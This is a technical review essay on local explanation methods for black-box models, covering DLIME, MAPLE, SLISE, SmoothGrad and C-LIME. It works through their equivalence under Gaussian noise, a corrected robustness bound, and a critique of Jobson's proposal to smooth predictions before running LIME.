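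In an appendix to the paper, the researchers imitated an SVM using windows of three widths. The narrow one, chosen because it matched the SVM's labels best, gave useful gradients along the class boundaries but zero gradients inside the regions. A wider one also gave gradients inside the regions, pointing towards the other class. The third was too wide and left only two gradient directions, with some gradients pointing the wrong way. The researchers suggest that the middle window may be more useful in practice, even though the narrow one imitated the SVM more accurately. Using the middle window would mean overriding their own rule for choosing σ, and they offer no other rule.

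Imitation is also harder with many features, because the data spread out. Two points that differ by 1 in every feature are 2 apart when there are four features, and 16 apart when there are 256. Baehrens and colleagues say only that fitting the imitation in high dimensions needs care, and point out that the classifier can label any number of extra points. But if the bank has no more real applications, someone has to make up those extra points, and the method then relies on artificial inputs again.

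More fundamentally, two classifiers that agree on all the labels get the same explanation. Suppose that everyone in the bank's files with a high income also has low debts. A model that uses only income and a model that uses only debts could then label every file identically. With several features, the slope formula still holds if m₁ and m₀ are lists of averages, so the explanation points from the average rejected neighbour to the average approved one. If approved neighbours earn 5 thousand more and owe 3 thousand less, the scores for income and debts are in the ratio 5 to −3, whichever model the bank uses. A query about an applicant with a high income and high debts could distinguish the models, but the files contain no such applicant.

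### Three ways to pick real neighbours

Later methods that rely on existing records mostly fit a regression, as LIME does, and differ in which records they give it.

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019), a deterministic version of LIME, groups the training records into clusters. It starts with every record as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. The merges form a tree, which DLIME cuts where the gap between successive merges is largest. To explain an input, it finds the nearest training record and fits a linear regression to all the records in that record's cluster. None of these steps is random, so repeated runs give the same explanation.

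Zafar and Khan ran DLIME and LIME ten times each on one randomly selected patient from each of three medical datasets. They measured the average Jaccard distance between runs, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index. The distance was zero for DLIME. For LIME, it was between 9% and 18% when the black box was a random forest and between 39% and 58% when it was a small neural network.

The zeros follow from the design and would appear even if the explanations were wrong. LIME would also score zero with a fixed random seed. The longer journal version, *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability* (2021), acknowledges this and instead argues for clusters because randomly generated data can differ greatly from the data the model was built for. It also explains that DLIME doesn't simply use the nearest neighbours because they can give noisy results where classes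 overlap.

However, DLIME's clusters can be very large. For all three medical datasets, DLIME cut the tree into two clusters, so a patient's "neighbourhood" was one of two groups that made up the whole training set. In the four-record example, the clusters are {−2, −1} and {1, 2}. The applicant at 0.5 joins the approved cluster, where every label is 1, so the regression gives x a score of zero on every run.

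Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Tilia*, found that DLIME fit poorly in practice. They explained random forests on eight datasets and measured R² on each method's own samples. DLIME's R² was 0.00 on phoneme data and 0.02 on diabetes data, compared with 0.21 and 0.73 for LIME. DLIME did better than LIME on one high-dimensional dataset, with 0.89 against 0.69. These figures need some caution because Li and colleagues also report Jaccard distances of 0.51 to 0.69 between DLIME runs. A method with no random steps should have a distance of zero if the data and the black box stay the same, and their stability analysis doesn't explain the difference.

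MAPLE uses a random forest to decide which records count as neighbours. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, train the forest on the black box's predictions and then check, tree by tree, which training records end up in the same leaf as the input. A record's weight is

w(xᵢ, x) = average over all trees of (1/number of training records in x's leaf if xᵢ is in it, and 0 otherwise).

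With two trees, a record that shares a leaf of four records with the input in one tree and no leaf in the other gets a weight of (1/4 + 0)/2 = 0.125. MAPLE then fits a weighted linear regression, using only the features that matter most in the first splits of the trees, and needs no σ. The neighbourhood is narrow where the black box's output changes quickly and wide where it hardly changes, and features that have no effect don't restrict it.

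This adaptation is a disadvantage for the step function. Trees trained on a step split at or near the jump, so nearly all the neighbours of the applicant at 0.5 are approved applicants and the regression is flat. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that a zero coefficient may mean either that a feature is irrelevant or that it acts through a jump. To tell which, they propose looking at where the neighbours lie. In a test with 200 points and a noisy step, the most influential neighbours of a point near the jump were all to one side of it, and they changed abruptly when the point crossed the jump. For a straight-line function, the neighbours stayed roughly centred on the point and shifted gradually. MAPLE can therefore show the user that a zero coefficient may be misleading, which DLIME can't.

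Plumb and colleagues also compared MAPLE with LIME on eight datasets, with a support vector model as the black box. They added Gaussian noise to every standardised feature of each test input and measured how well each explanation predicted the black box's output at the new points. With a noise level of 0.1, MAPLE had the lower error on seven datasets. On the car fuel economy dataset, its error was 0.15 and LIME's was 0.28. With a noise level of 0.25, MAPLE was significantly better on four datasets, and LIME was significantly better on the three with the most features (70, 103 and 103).

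Noise of 0.25 is small compared with the spacing of the data, although they regard it as unreasonably wide for a local explanation in high dimensions. With 103 features, it moves a point about 2.5 units (0.25 × √103), while two randomly chosen records are typically about 14 units apart (√(2 × 103)). MAPLE has to learn about this small region from records that may lie well outside it, whereas LIME can query the black box at points arbitrarily close to the input.

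SLISE ignores distance altogether. Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining any black box model using real data*, look for a linear model that passes exactly through the input's prediction and comes within a tolerance ε of the black box on as many other records as possible. If rᵢ is the linear model's error on record i and n is the number of records, SLISE minimises

Σ (rᵢ²/n − ε²) over the records with |rᵢ| ≤ ε,

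plus penalties on the coefficients. Each record within the tolerance lowers the total by nearly ε², and records outside it have no influence. Finding the exact best answer is computationally intractable in general, so SLISE starts with an easier, smoothed version of the problem and gradually sharpens it.

For classifiers, SLISE converts probabilities to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which are infinite for hard labels of 0 and 1. If one skips the conversion, leaves out the penalties and treats the labels in the four-record example as numbers, the explanation depends on the error tolerance, ε. With ε = 0.1, a flat line fits both approved applicants and no other line fits more applicants, so x gets a score of zero. With ε = 0.4, a line with a slope of 0.46 fits three of the four applicants and is selected instead. Björklund and colleagues choose ε so that about half the dataset falls within the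 tolerance. The resulting model may describe many records far from the input, so it is "local" mainly in the sense that it is exact at the input.

In their comparison with LIME and SHAP (the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP), SLISE's explanations matched the black box on the largest share of other records, as expected, since SLISE searches for exactly that. They were also generally the best at predicting the black box's output for the input's nearest neighbour, which is a fairer test. But using real data didn't guarantee stable results across random seeds. Repeated runs agreed less well on a small dataset of cars and on images of digits, where there were few records relative to the number of features.

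### What real records gain and lose

The clearest advantage of smoothing over real records is that they contain only possible values. Burger drew 5,000 artificial samples around each of 250 people in census data, using five numerical features. About 73% of the samples contained an impossible value, such as a negative age or more than 168 working hours in a week. Preserving the correlations between features made no difference. Capital gains and capital losses probably account for most of the impossible values, because both are zero for most people. Noise makes a zero negative half the time, so two such columns produce at least one impossible value in 75% of samples.

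How much this matters depends on the black box. A decision tree trained only on gains of zero or more will normally make the same prediction for a gain of −500 as for a gain of zero. A neural network extrapolates, so its output for the same impossible value can be anything.

Björklund and colleagues give an example from particle physics in which the problem is more obvious. Their black box classifies sprays of particles by whether a quark or a gluon produced them, using images in which each pixel records energy. Greying out a patch, as LIME does, adds or removes particles and can violate the conservation of energy. When the researchers changed the pixels that each method ranked highest, they found that only SLISE consistently picked pixels that mattered to the prediction.

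They also answer the problem of the two bank models that agree on every file. Models that fit the same data equally well can behave differently where there are no data, and an explanation based on artificial inputs will accurately show the difference. They ask how relevant that difference is to a user who will never meet such a case. It may not matter to an applicant whose finances resemble those in the files. But it matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses income or debts, or to the bank if next year's applicants are different.

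Björklund and colleagues needed an artificial input themselves to check one of their explanations. SLISE had indicated that a digit classifier recognised a 2 largely by the horizontal stroke at the bottom. No real digit in the dataset could have tested this as directly, so they drew an image of only that stroke. The classifier gave it a 66.3% probability of being a 2.

Sparse data are a problem for all of these methods. Zafar and Khan warn that a small dataset can produce poor clusters and therefore inaccurate explanations. The Parzen window can fail without any visible sign. Suppose a fifth applicant has a margin of 6, far above anyone on file. With σ = 0.25, the four records have a combined weight of less than 10⁻⁵⁵ at that point. The formula divides by this total, so the estimated probability of approval is still 1.000. Reporting the total weight next to the explanation would reveal that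 the bank has no similar applicants on file.

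## When do smoothing and sampling give the same explanation?

SmoothGrad and C-LIME generate as many neighbours as needed by adding Gaussian noise to the input, so they don't need real records close to it, as methods that smooth over real records do. Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same explanation if they use the same noise and unlimited samples, but the proof requires a condition that decision trees and hard-label classifiers don't meet.

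### Two uses of the same noise

To support their conjecture that small-scale fluctuations in the gradient are meaningless, Smilkov and colleagues moved in tiny steps from one image to a noisy copy that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed sharply. SmoothGrad therefore computes the average

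SG(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ),

where n is the number of copies and each εᵢ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. On photographs, a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave maps that were clear and still followed the structure of the image. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps. The researchers judged all this by eye, since nobody knows the correct map, so it's evidence that the maps are readable rather than accurate.

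The noise gives some copies impossible pixel values, such as values darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these as a separate source of noise in the map, with a share of up to 12.6% by its own measure. C-LIME draws the same kind of copies, so it would also query the model on impossible images.

Agarwal and colleagues defined C-LIME as a version of LIME simple enough to analyse. It draws copies a₁, …, aₙ from a Gaussian centred on the input, queries the black box on each, and finds the w and b that minimise

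(1/n) Σ (f(aᵢ) − w·aᵢ − b)².

The explanation is w, the list of slopes. All copies have equal weight because the Gaussian already places more of them near the input. The features keep their original values, and C-LIME does not penalise the size or number of coefficients. Unlike SmoothGrad, C-LIME needs only the model's outputs.

### Why the answers coincide

The argument is easiest to follow with one feature. Write each copy as a = x + ε.

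For C-LIME with unlimited samples, the best line minimises E[(f(a) − wa − b)²]. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(a)] − wx, so the line passes through the average output at x. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

E[ε(f(a) − E[f(a)] − wε)] = 0.

The noise has mean zero and E[ε²] = σ², so

w = E[ε f(a)]/σ² = cov(a, f(a))/σ².

The covariance, cov, measures how far the input and the output rise and fall together.

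SmoothGrad's limit is the average slope, E[f′(x + ε)]. If φ is the density of the noise, this equals ∫ f′(x + e)φ(e) de. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to φ:

∫ f′(x + e)φ(e) de = −∫ f(x + e)φ′(e) de.

The boundary terms vanish because the Gaussian density falls to zero faster than f grows. Substituting the density's derivative, φ′(e) = −(e/σ²)φ(e), turns the right-hand side into E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ², which is C-LIME's slope. The identity is called Stein's lemma.

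With several features, both methods give Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise and cov(a, f(a)) lists each feature's covariance with the output. If the noise is independent across features and has the same standard deviation σ in each, the score for debts is the covariance between debts and the output, divided by σ². Tan and colleagues derive the same identity as a special case of GLIME.

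The explanation that the two methods share is also the slope of the smoothed function. This function can be written as f_σ(x) = ∫ f(t)φ(t − x) dt, where x appears only in the noise density φ. Differentiating with respect to x therefore means differentiating φ rather than f, and again gives E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ². *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (2024) extends this argument to other kinds of noise. The argument requires the noise density to be absolutely continuous, but it does not require f to be differentiable.

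As a check, take f(x) = x³ at x = 1 with σ = 1. The smoothed function is x³ + 3x, which has a slope of 6 at x = 1. The average of the gradients 3(1 + ε)² and the covariance of the perturbed copies 1 + ε with their cubes are also 6. Both methods therefore give the same slope, which is twice the model's own gradient of 3.

### A jump breaks the equivalence

Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function, but the running example shows that this is too broad. The following calculation is not in their paper.

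The applicant's margin is x = 0.5, the cut-off is 0 and σ = 1. The black box approves a noisy copy with probability p = 0.691. The approved copies have an average margin m₁ of 1.01 and the rejected ones an average m₀ of −0.64. When the output is 0 or 1, the covariance works out as p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), so C-LIME's slope is

0.691 × 0.309 × 1.65 = 0.352.

This is the slope formula for the Parzen window, with Gaussian copies in place of past applicants. It also matches the slope of the smoothed step, which is the height of the standard Gaussian density at 0.5.

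SmoothGrad gives 0 however many copies it averages, because the step's gradient is 0 at every copy that doesn't land exactly on the cut-off. Every run gives the same answer, so SmoothGrad would get a perfect score on a test of seed stability.

The version of Stein's lemma that Agarwal and colleagues quote requires only that the gradient exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. The step meets both conditions, but integration by parts fails for it because its slope integrates to 0 while the step itself rises by 1. The missing condition is absolute continuity, which means that the change in a function between any two points equals the integral of its slope between them. Any Lipschitz function satisfies this condition. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, have kinks but no jumps, so the theorem holds for them.

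For decision trees, random forests and any model that returns hard labels, only the version that uses outputs works. Robotics researchers met the same problem when they tried to improve a robot's behaviour using gradients from simulators, where a collision can make the outcome jump. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) used the same step function to show that averaged gradients are biased and that an estimate from outputs is not.

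### How many samples each method needs

With unlimited samples the choice between the two methods wouldn't matter for a continuous model. With a limited number it does, and Agarwal and colleagues give a sufficient number of copies for each. Let d be the number of features, G the largest length of the model's gradient, η the allowed distance from the limiting explanation, and δ the allowed probability of exceeding it. SmoothGrad needs at most

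n = C (G/η)² ln(d/δ)

copies. For a model with outputs between −1 and 1, C-LIME needs at most

n = C d ln(d/δ)/m²,

where m is the smallest of ησ², ησ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖ and 1/σ², and ‖x‖ is the input's distance from the origin. The constants C are unspecified, so the formulas show only how the requirement grows. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles C-LIME's bound and barely changes SmoothGrad's. When σ is small, halving it can multiply C-LIME's bound by 64, while SmoothGrad's stays the same.

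The proof for SmoothGrad treats the features separately, which requires d times as many copies as stated. The bound still holds, because standard inequalities for averages of bounded vectors give one at least as good. C-LIME's bound is harder to repair. Measuring income from a different zero can't change a slope, so the bound shouldn't depend on ‖x‖. It does because the proof fits a line through the origin, without the intercept b. For the step at 0.5, such a line has a slope of 0.558 instead of 0.352. Moving the origin to the input doesn't help, because ‖x‖ is then zero and the bound is infinite.

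A simpler reason to expect gradients to converge faster is that each one carries more information than a single model output. If the model is exactly linear, one gradient gives all d slopes, whereas C-LIME needs d + 1 outputs to determine its line. If the model is curved, such as the sum of the squares of d features, a large-sample calculation shows that C-LIME needs (d + 4)/2 times as many copies as SmoothGrad for the same accuracy, or 2.5 times as many with one feature and 9.5 times with 15. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so C-LIME would need more than 150,000 queries before its line was even unique, whereas SmoothGrad uses about 50 gradients. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* gives the same reason why, in a related pair of estimators, the one that uses gradients usually varies less.

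The advantage can reverse when the model is continuous but very steep. Suppose the step becomes a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01 around the cut-off. The function no longer jumps, so both methods give 0.352 with unlimited samples. But only about one copy in 284 lands on the ramp, where the slope is 100, so with 50 copies SmoothGrad returns exactly 0 in 84% of runs and 2 or more in the rest. C-LIME's typical error with 50 copies is about 0.04.

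Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias", because the estimate is right on average but looks biased in any sample of realistic size. They also warn that low variation between gradient samples doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. In a follow-up, *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) caution that the usual estimate from outputs is so noisy that using it to detect jumps takes many samples and separate tuning for each task. They propose a lighter test that switches between the two estimators where the function isn't smooth. Someone explaining a very steep network could similarly compute both SmoothGrad and C-LIME and treat a large gap between them as a warning.

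### The experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested their results on three classification tasks. The first used 1,000 artificial points with two features, in two overlapping clusters. The second used 15 features to predict bankruptcy among 10,503 Polish companies, and the third used 11 features to predict which of 12,330 online shopping sessions would end in a purchase. For each task they trained a neural network with two layers of 10 units, reaching test accuracies between 96.3% and 99.8%.

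Every test point was explained with both smoothing and sampling at σ = 1, and the absolute differences between the two sets of scores were added up. On all three datasets, the average difference was small by about 100 perturbations, far fewer than the bounds require.

To measure robustness, they made 10 neighbours of each test point by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, explained the point and its neighbours, and recorded the largest change in the explanation. The average of these maxima fell towards zero for both methods as the number of perturbations grew. SmoothGrad levelled off by about 200 perturbations, and closer to zero than C-LIME. The paper describes SmoothGrad as the more robust method at a fixed number of perturbations. But the two methods have the same limit, so any lasting gap between them must come from sampling noise, and reflects seed stability more than input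 robustness.

The experiments support the theorem, but they were run under favourable conditions. The networks used ELU activations, which produce a smooth function without jumps, so the failure on the step could not have appeared. The neighbourhood was also very wide. The researchers rescaled the company and shopping features to a standard deviation of 1, so noise with σ = 1 scatters the copies about as widely as the whole dataset.

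When Agarwal and colleagues reduced σ² to 0.1 and 0.01 on the bankruptcy data, the methods needed fewer samples to agree and to become robust. C-LIME's bound suggests the opposite, since it grows as σ shrinks. They suspect that this mismatch comes from their worst-case analysis. The sum of squares supports their suspicion, because the sampling error of both methods there is proportional to σ. The error shrinks with σ because any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region. The methods needed more samples to agree on a bankruptcy model that was trained for 16 rounds instead of 60 and had an accuracy of 86%.

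### The robustness theorem

The paper's other main result is that both explanations are Lipschitz, with constant

L = G/(2σ).

If the gradient is never longer than 1 and σ = 1, moving the input by 0.1 should change the explanation by at most 0.05.

The function f(x) = |x| contradicts this. Its slope is −1 or 1, so G = 1 and the theorem gives L = 0.5. The smoothed slope is the probability that a noisy copy is positive minus the probability that it is negative. At x = 0 these probabilities are equal, so the smoothed slope is 0. At x = 0.1 they are 0.540 and 0.460, so it is 0.080. The smoothed slope therefore changes by 0.080 when x changes by 0.1, a ratio of 0.80, which is well above 0.5. Rounding off the corner at zero very slightly hardly changes these numbers, so the corner isn't responsible for the contradiction.

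The mistake is in the appendix. The proof compares the average gradients around two nearby inputs and shows that they differ by at most G times ∫|p − q|, where p and q are the two probability densities. It then treats this integral as the total variation distance and applies Pinsker's inequality, which bounds that distance by a measure of how distinguishable the distributions are. The paper's form of Pinsker's inequality applies to half the integral, so the proof loses a factor of 2. Restoring it gives L = G/σ.

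One can do better by calculating the distance between two Gaussians exactly, which gives

L = √(2/π) · G/σ ≈ 0.80 G/σ.

The ratio for |x| approaches this value near zero, so no smaller constant can hold for every function. Research on defending classifiers against tampered inputs uses the same constant. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves the bound for smoothed classifiers at σ = 1, and *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) proves it for any σ.

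The correction makes the guarantee 60% weaker but keeps its form. Doubling σ still halves the bound, which still doesn't depend on the number of features. The bound still covers only the limiting explanation, so it excludes the additional error from sampling noise.

Jumps also cause a problem for this formula. A step's gradient is zero wherever it exists, so G = 0 and the formula implies that the explanation never changes. That is true of SmoothGrad, which always returns 0, but C-LIME's slope falls from 0.399 at the cut-off to 0.352 at 0.5. A bound for hard labels has to use the range of the outputs instead. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, the second derivative of the smoothed function is at most 0.48/σ² in any direction, so C-LIME's limit is Lipschitz with that constant. Halving σ quadruples this bound, so the guarantee for hard labels weakens faster as the neighbourhood shrinks.

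Gaussian smoothing also limits how large an explanation can be. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of robust neural networks, gives a bound for any measurable function f with values between 0 and 1. If Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, then Ψ⁻¹(f_σ(x)) changes by at most 1/σ for each unit that the input moves. For an applicant with a smoothed approval probability of 0.691 and σ = 1, the smoothed function of any black box therefore has a slope of at most 0.352, which the smoothed step function reaches.

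### What ordinary LIME changes

The equivalence holds for C-LIME, but most people use LIME. LIME's distance weights affect the equivalence less than the other differences between the two methods. If the samples come from a Gaussian centred on the input and the kernel is also Gaussian, their product is a narrower Gaussian, and the weighted fit gives the slope of the function smoothed with that narrower Gaussian. With a sampling standard deviation of 1 and a LIME kernel of exp(−D²), the effective σ is 0.58.

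Binning breaks the equivalence because the coefficient then compares bands instead of converging to a slope. In the earlier step example, binning gave a coefficient of 0.67. It would still give 0.67 if the bank moved its cut-off, as long as the outputs, the bands and the share of approved samples in each band stayed the same.

Han and colleagues showed that for a linear model, LIME with on/off features returns each weight multiplied by the input's value, rather than the weight alone. Suppose the probability of repayment rises by 0.004 per thousand pounds of income, and the applicant earns 30 thousand. SmoothGrad and C-LIME give 0.004. Switching income off by setting it to zero gives 0.12, the whole contribution of the applicant's income. This score depends on the reference value, so if "off" means an income of 20 thousand, it is 0.04. Han and colleagues confirmed the pattern on 100 test points,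 using a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. SmoothGrad recovered the regression's weights, while LIME recovered the weights multiplied by the inputs.

Explanations that use on/off features can also miss an influence completely, because they test only two values of each feature. Han and colleagues give the example of a sine wave. If the wave crosses zero at the input's value, its height there is the same as at a reference value of zero, so LIME finds no effect, however much the wave varies between those two values.

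A ridge penalty λ shrinks the scores, which Agarwal and colleagues derive as (Σ + λI)⁻¹cov(a, f(a)), where I is the identity matrix. If every feature has the same σ, the penalty multiplies all the scores by σ²/(σ² + λ) and doesn't change their order. For the step with σ = 1 and λ = 1, the slope halves to 0.176. If the features have different spreads, the order can change. With λ = 1, a feature with variance 1 keeps half its score, while one with variance 0.01 keeps about 1%. SmoothGrad and unpenalised C-LIME generally give every feature a nonzero score, whereas the lasso can set some scores to zero.

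### One framework for both

Under Han and colleagues' general definition of a local approximation, SmoothGrad and C-LIME differ only in the loss. C-LIME uses the squared difference between outputs. SmoothGrad corresponds to a gradient-matching loss, the squared difference between gradients. A linear model has the same gradient w everywhere, so the loss over n copies is

(1/n) Σ ‖∇f(aᵢ) − w‖²,

and the w that minimises it is the average of the gradients. This holds for any n copies. C-LIME and SmoothGrad, by contrast, generally give different answers on the same finite set of copies and meet only in the limit.

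The framework also covers Integrated Gradients and Occlusion. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight line from zero to the input and multiplies the average by the input. Occlusion removes one feature at a time.

| Method | How it alters the input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | Adds Gaussian noise, with σ shrinking to zero | Gradient matching |
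| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | Multiplies by a random number close to 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | Switches features on or off, weighted by its kernel | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Switches features on or off, with game-theory weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | Switches off one feature at a time | Squared error |

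Han and colleagues compared explanations of a neural network trained on the life-expectancy data and found that the methods fell into two groups. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar scores. LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion formed a second group with Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, even though the last two use gradients. How a method altered the input therefore mattered more than whether it used gradients. This fits their theorem that no explanation is best over every neighbourhood.

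The framework has the same gap as the equivalence theorem. Han and colleagues integrate the gradients to argue that a gradient-matching loss of zero means the linear model equals the black box up to a constant. But a horizontal line has zero loss for the step, because the step's slope is also zero everywhere except at the cut-off. By that measure the line is a perfect approximation, even though it gives every applicant the same output while the bank rejects only those below 0.

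## Does smoothing a model's predictions before running LIME make the explanations more robust?

C-LIME already smooths the black box, because the line it fits has the slope of the smoothed function. In a short workshop paper, *Want robust explanations?*, Jobson (2022) proposed smoothing the predictions separately before running LIME on them. In the paper's one test, a measure of how sharply explanations change from record to record fell by about 6%. The test can't show whether the smoothing caused that drop, and a wider neighbourhood might have the same effect with far fewer queries.

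### Is the model or LIME to blame?

LIME can give two similar applicants very different explanations even when the model gives them nearly the same score. Jobson lists random sampling and binning as possible causes, but hypothesises that the real problem is that the model's predictions are jagged.

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) provides mixed evidence. On artificial data with two features, LIME's explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a neural network, which fits the hypothesis that smoother predictions make explanations more robust. On a handwritten digit, however, slight noise sometimes changed LIME's explanation dramatically even though it barely changed the network's probability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute LIME's sensitivity on digits to its sparse explanations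 based on superpixels.

Jobson also relies on a theoretical result about small changes to the model, from *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020). Jobson reads it as showing that LIME is robust to mild perturbations when it has many samples, and concludes that the instability must come from somewhere else. But the result does not cover small changes to the input. With default settings and unlimited samples, LIME gives the same explanation for any two applicants whose features fall into the same bands, so the explanation can jump when a feature crosses the edge of a band. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) concludes that LIME with binning fails the paper's robustness criterion however smooth the model is.

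### The method and its one test

Whenever LIME queries a point, Jobson's method makes 100 copies of it, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every feature, queries the black box on each copy and returns the mean output. LIME then explains this mean instead of the original output.

Jobson tested the method on the Boston housing data, a set of 506 records for predicting house prices. The black box was a random forest with default settings, and each explanation could use only three features. To measure robustness, Jobson defined the Lipschitz Discontinuity Score,

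LDS = (1/N) Σᵢ max over j ≠ i of ‖e(xᵢ) − e(xⱼ)‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,

where N is the number of records and e(x) is the list of LIME coefficients for record x. For each record, one finds the other record that gives the largest change in explanation per unit of distance. The score is the average of these largest ratios, so lower is better.

Jobson used 10-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn, to estimate a score of 2.78 for ordinary LIME and 2.60 for LIME with smoothing. Jobson calls the experiment preliminary but the improvement substantial. The paper gives no error bars, although the spread of scores across the ten parts would have provided rough ones.

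### What the score mixes together

Suppose three applicants have margins of 0.5, 0.6 and 3, and C-LIME explains the step function at each of them with σ = 1. Its slopes are 0.352, 0.333 and 0.004. For each of the first two applicants, the largest ratio is 0.19, which comes from comparing them with each other. The third has no close neighbour, so its largest ratio, 0.14, comes from a comparison with the first applicant, 2.5 units away. The first and third applicants should have different explanations, since one is near the cut-off and the other is far above it, but the difference still raises the score.

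Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, whose measure Jobson adapted, avoid this by comparing only inputs within a distance of 0.1. They argue that there is no reason to expect very distant inputs to have similar explanations.

Sampling noise also raises the score, especially for close neighbours. If a new random seed moved the first applicant's slope from 0.352 to 0.372, the ratio for the first two applicants would rise from 0.19 to 0.39. Because the score is the maximum ratio, it tends to pick out pairs whose ratios noise has raised. Explaining every record several times, as *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* does, would show how much of the 2.78 is due to the random seed.

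The score also depends on the size of the coefficients. If smoothing made every coefficient 6% smaller, the score would fall by 6%, even though the features kept the same relative importance.

The scale of the features also matters, and the paper doesn't state whether Jobson rescaled them. In the Boston data, property tax rates run from 187 to 711 and nitric oxide concentrations from 0.385 to 0.871. Without rescaling, noise of 0.1 would hardly change the tax rate but would move the nitric oxide concentration by about a fifth of its range. Distances between records would also depend mostly on tax and other features with large values.

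Finally, the paper has no measure of fidelity to the original forest, so it doesn't show whether smoothing made the explanations less accurate.

### Smoothing twice is smoothing once with a wider bandwidth

For C-LIME, we can calculate the expected effect of smoothing first exactly, though Jobson's paper doesn't include this calculation. Agarwal and colleagues proved that C-LIME is linear, meaning that its explanation of an average of several models is the average of its explanations of those models. The smoothed model is an average of copies of the black box, each shifted by a random amount. Explaining it is therefore the same as explaining the original model for many slightly different applicants and averaging the results.

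Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the noise used for smoothing and σ₂ that of the noise C-LIME uses for its fit. C-LIME gives the slope of E[g(x + ε₂)], where g is the model it explains. Here g is the smoothed model, g(x) = E[f(x + ε₁)], so

E[g(x + ε₂)] = E[f(x + ε₁ + ε₂)].

The sum of two independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances. Smoothing with σ₁ and then fitting with σ₂ therefore gives the same expected explanation as fitting the original model once with

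σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

With Jobson's noise of 0.1 and a fitting width of 1, the effective width is 1.005. This lowers C-LIME's slope for the step at x = 0.5 from 0.352 to 0.351.

The effect of smoothing on robustness depends on how narrow the fit already is. For the step, C-LIME's slope changes fastest at a distance σ from the cut-off, where it changes by 0.242/σ² per unit of x. The table shows how far this rate falls after smoothing with σ₁ = 0.1.

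| Fitting width σ₂ | Effective width after smoothing | Fastest change without smoothing | Fastest change with smoothing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 0.242 | 0.240 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.968 | 0.931 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.141 | 24.2 | 12.1 | 50% |

Smoothing a model's predictions before running C-LIME can make the explanations much more robust when C-LIME's neighbourhood is very narrow, but widening the neighbourhood would do the same without the extra step.

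### Why default LIME follows the rule only roughly

Default LIME departs from this rule because it bins the features. In the earlier example with band edges at −1, 0 and 1, an applicant just above 0 gets a score of 0.67, and one just below 0 gets −0.67. If applicants are spread evenly within the two middle bands, smoothing with σ₁ = 0.1 blurs the model near the cut-off and changes these scores to 0.61 and −0.61. The scores still jump at 0, and the gap is 8% smaller only because both scores are closer to zero.

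Turning off binning doesn't fully restore the rule. According to LIME's documentation, its samples for tabular data come by default from a Gaussian centred on the mean of the data, not on the input. With 12 standardised features and the default bandwidth of ¾√12, or about 2.6, the kernel-weighted samples have a standard deviation of about 0.9 in each feature, and their centre is more than three-quarters of the way from the input to the mean. Smoothing with noise of 0.1 widens this neighbourhood by less than 1%. Widening the kernel can't reproduce this effect exactly, because it also moves the centre closer to the mean.

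Feature selection is also an exception to the rule. By default, LIME adds features one at a time when an explanation is limited to six or fewer. With Jobson's limit of three, a slight change in the predictions can change which feature is added third, so that one coefficient drops to zero and another becomes nonzero. Smoothing may prevent this switch for some houses and cause it for others.

### A hundred queries for every sample

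By default, LIME uses 5,000 samples to explain each prediction on tabular data. With 100 predictions for each sample, Jobson's method needs 500,000 queries per explanation. If the time grows in proportion to the queries, the forest explanation that took Ribeiro and colleagues under 3 seconds could take up to 5 minutes. Liu and colleagues' exact smoothing is an alternative, but it requires access to the trees, so it can't be used when the forest is a black box.

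A decisive test would give ordinary LIME the same 500,000 queries, because more queries alone can make LIME steadier. In tests on image classifiers, *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) found that LIME's explanations became more consistent as the number of queries grew. Another way to use the extra queries would be to choose the number of samples with the hypothesis test that Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) introduced in *S-LIME*.

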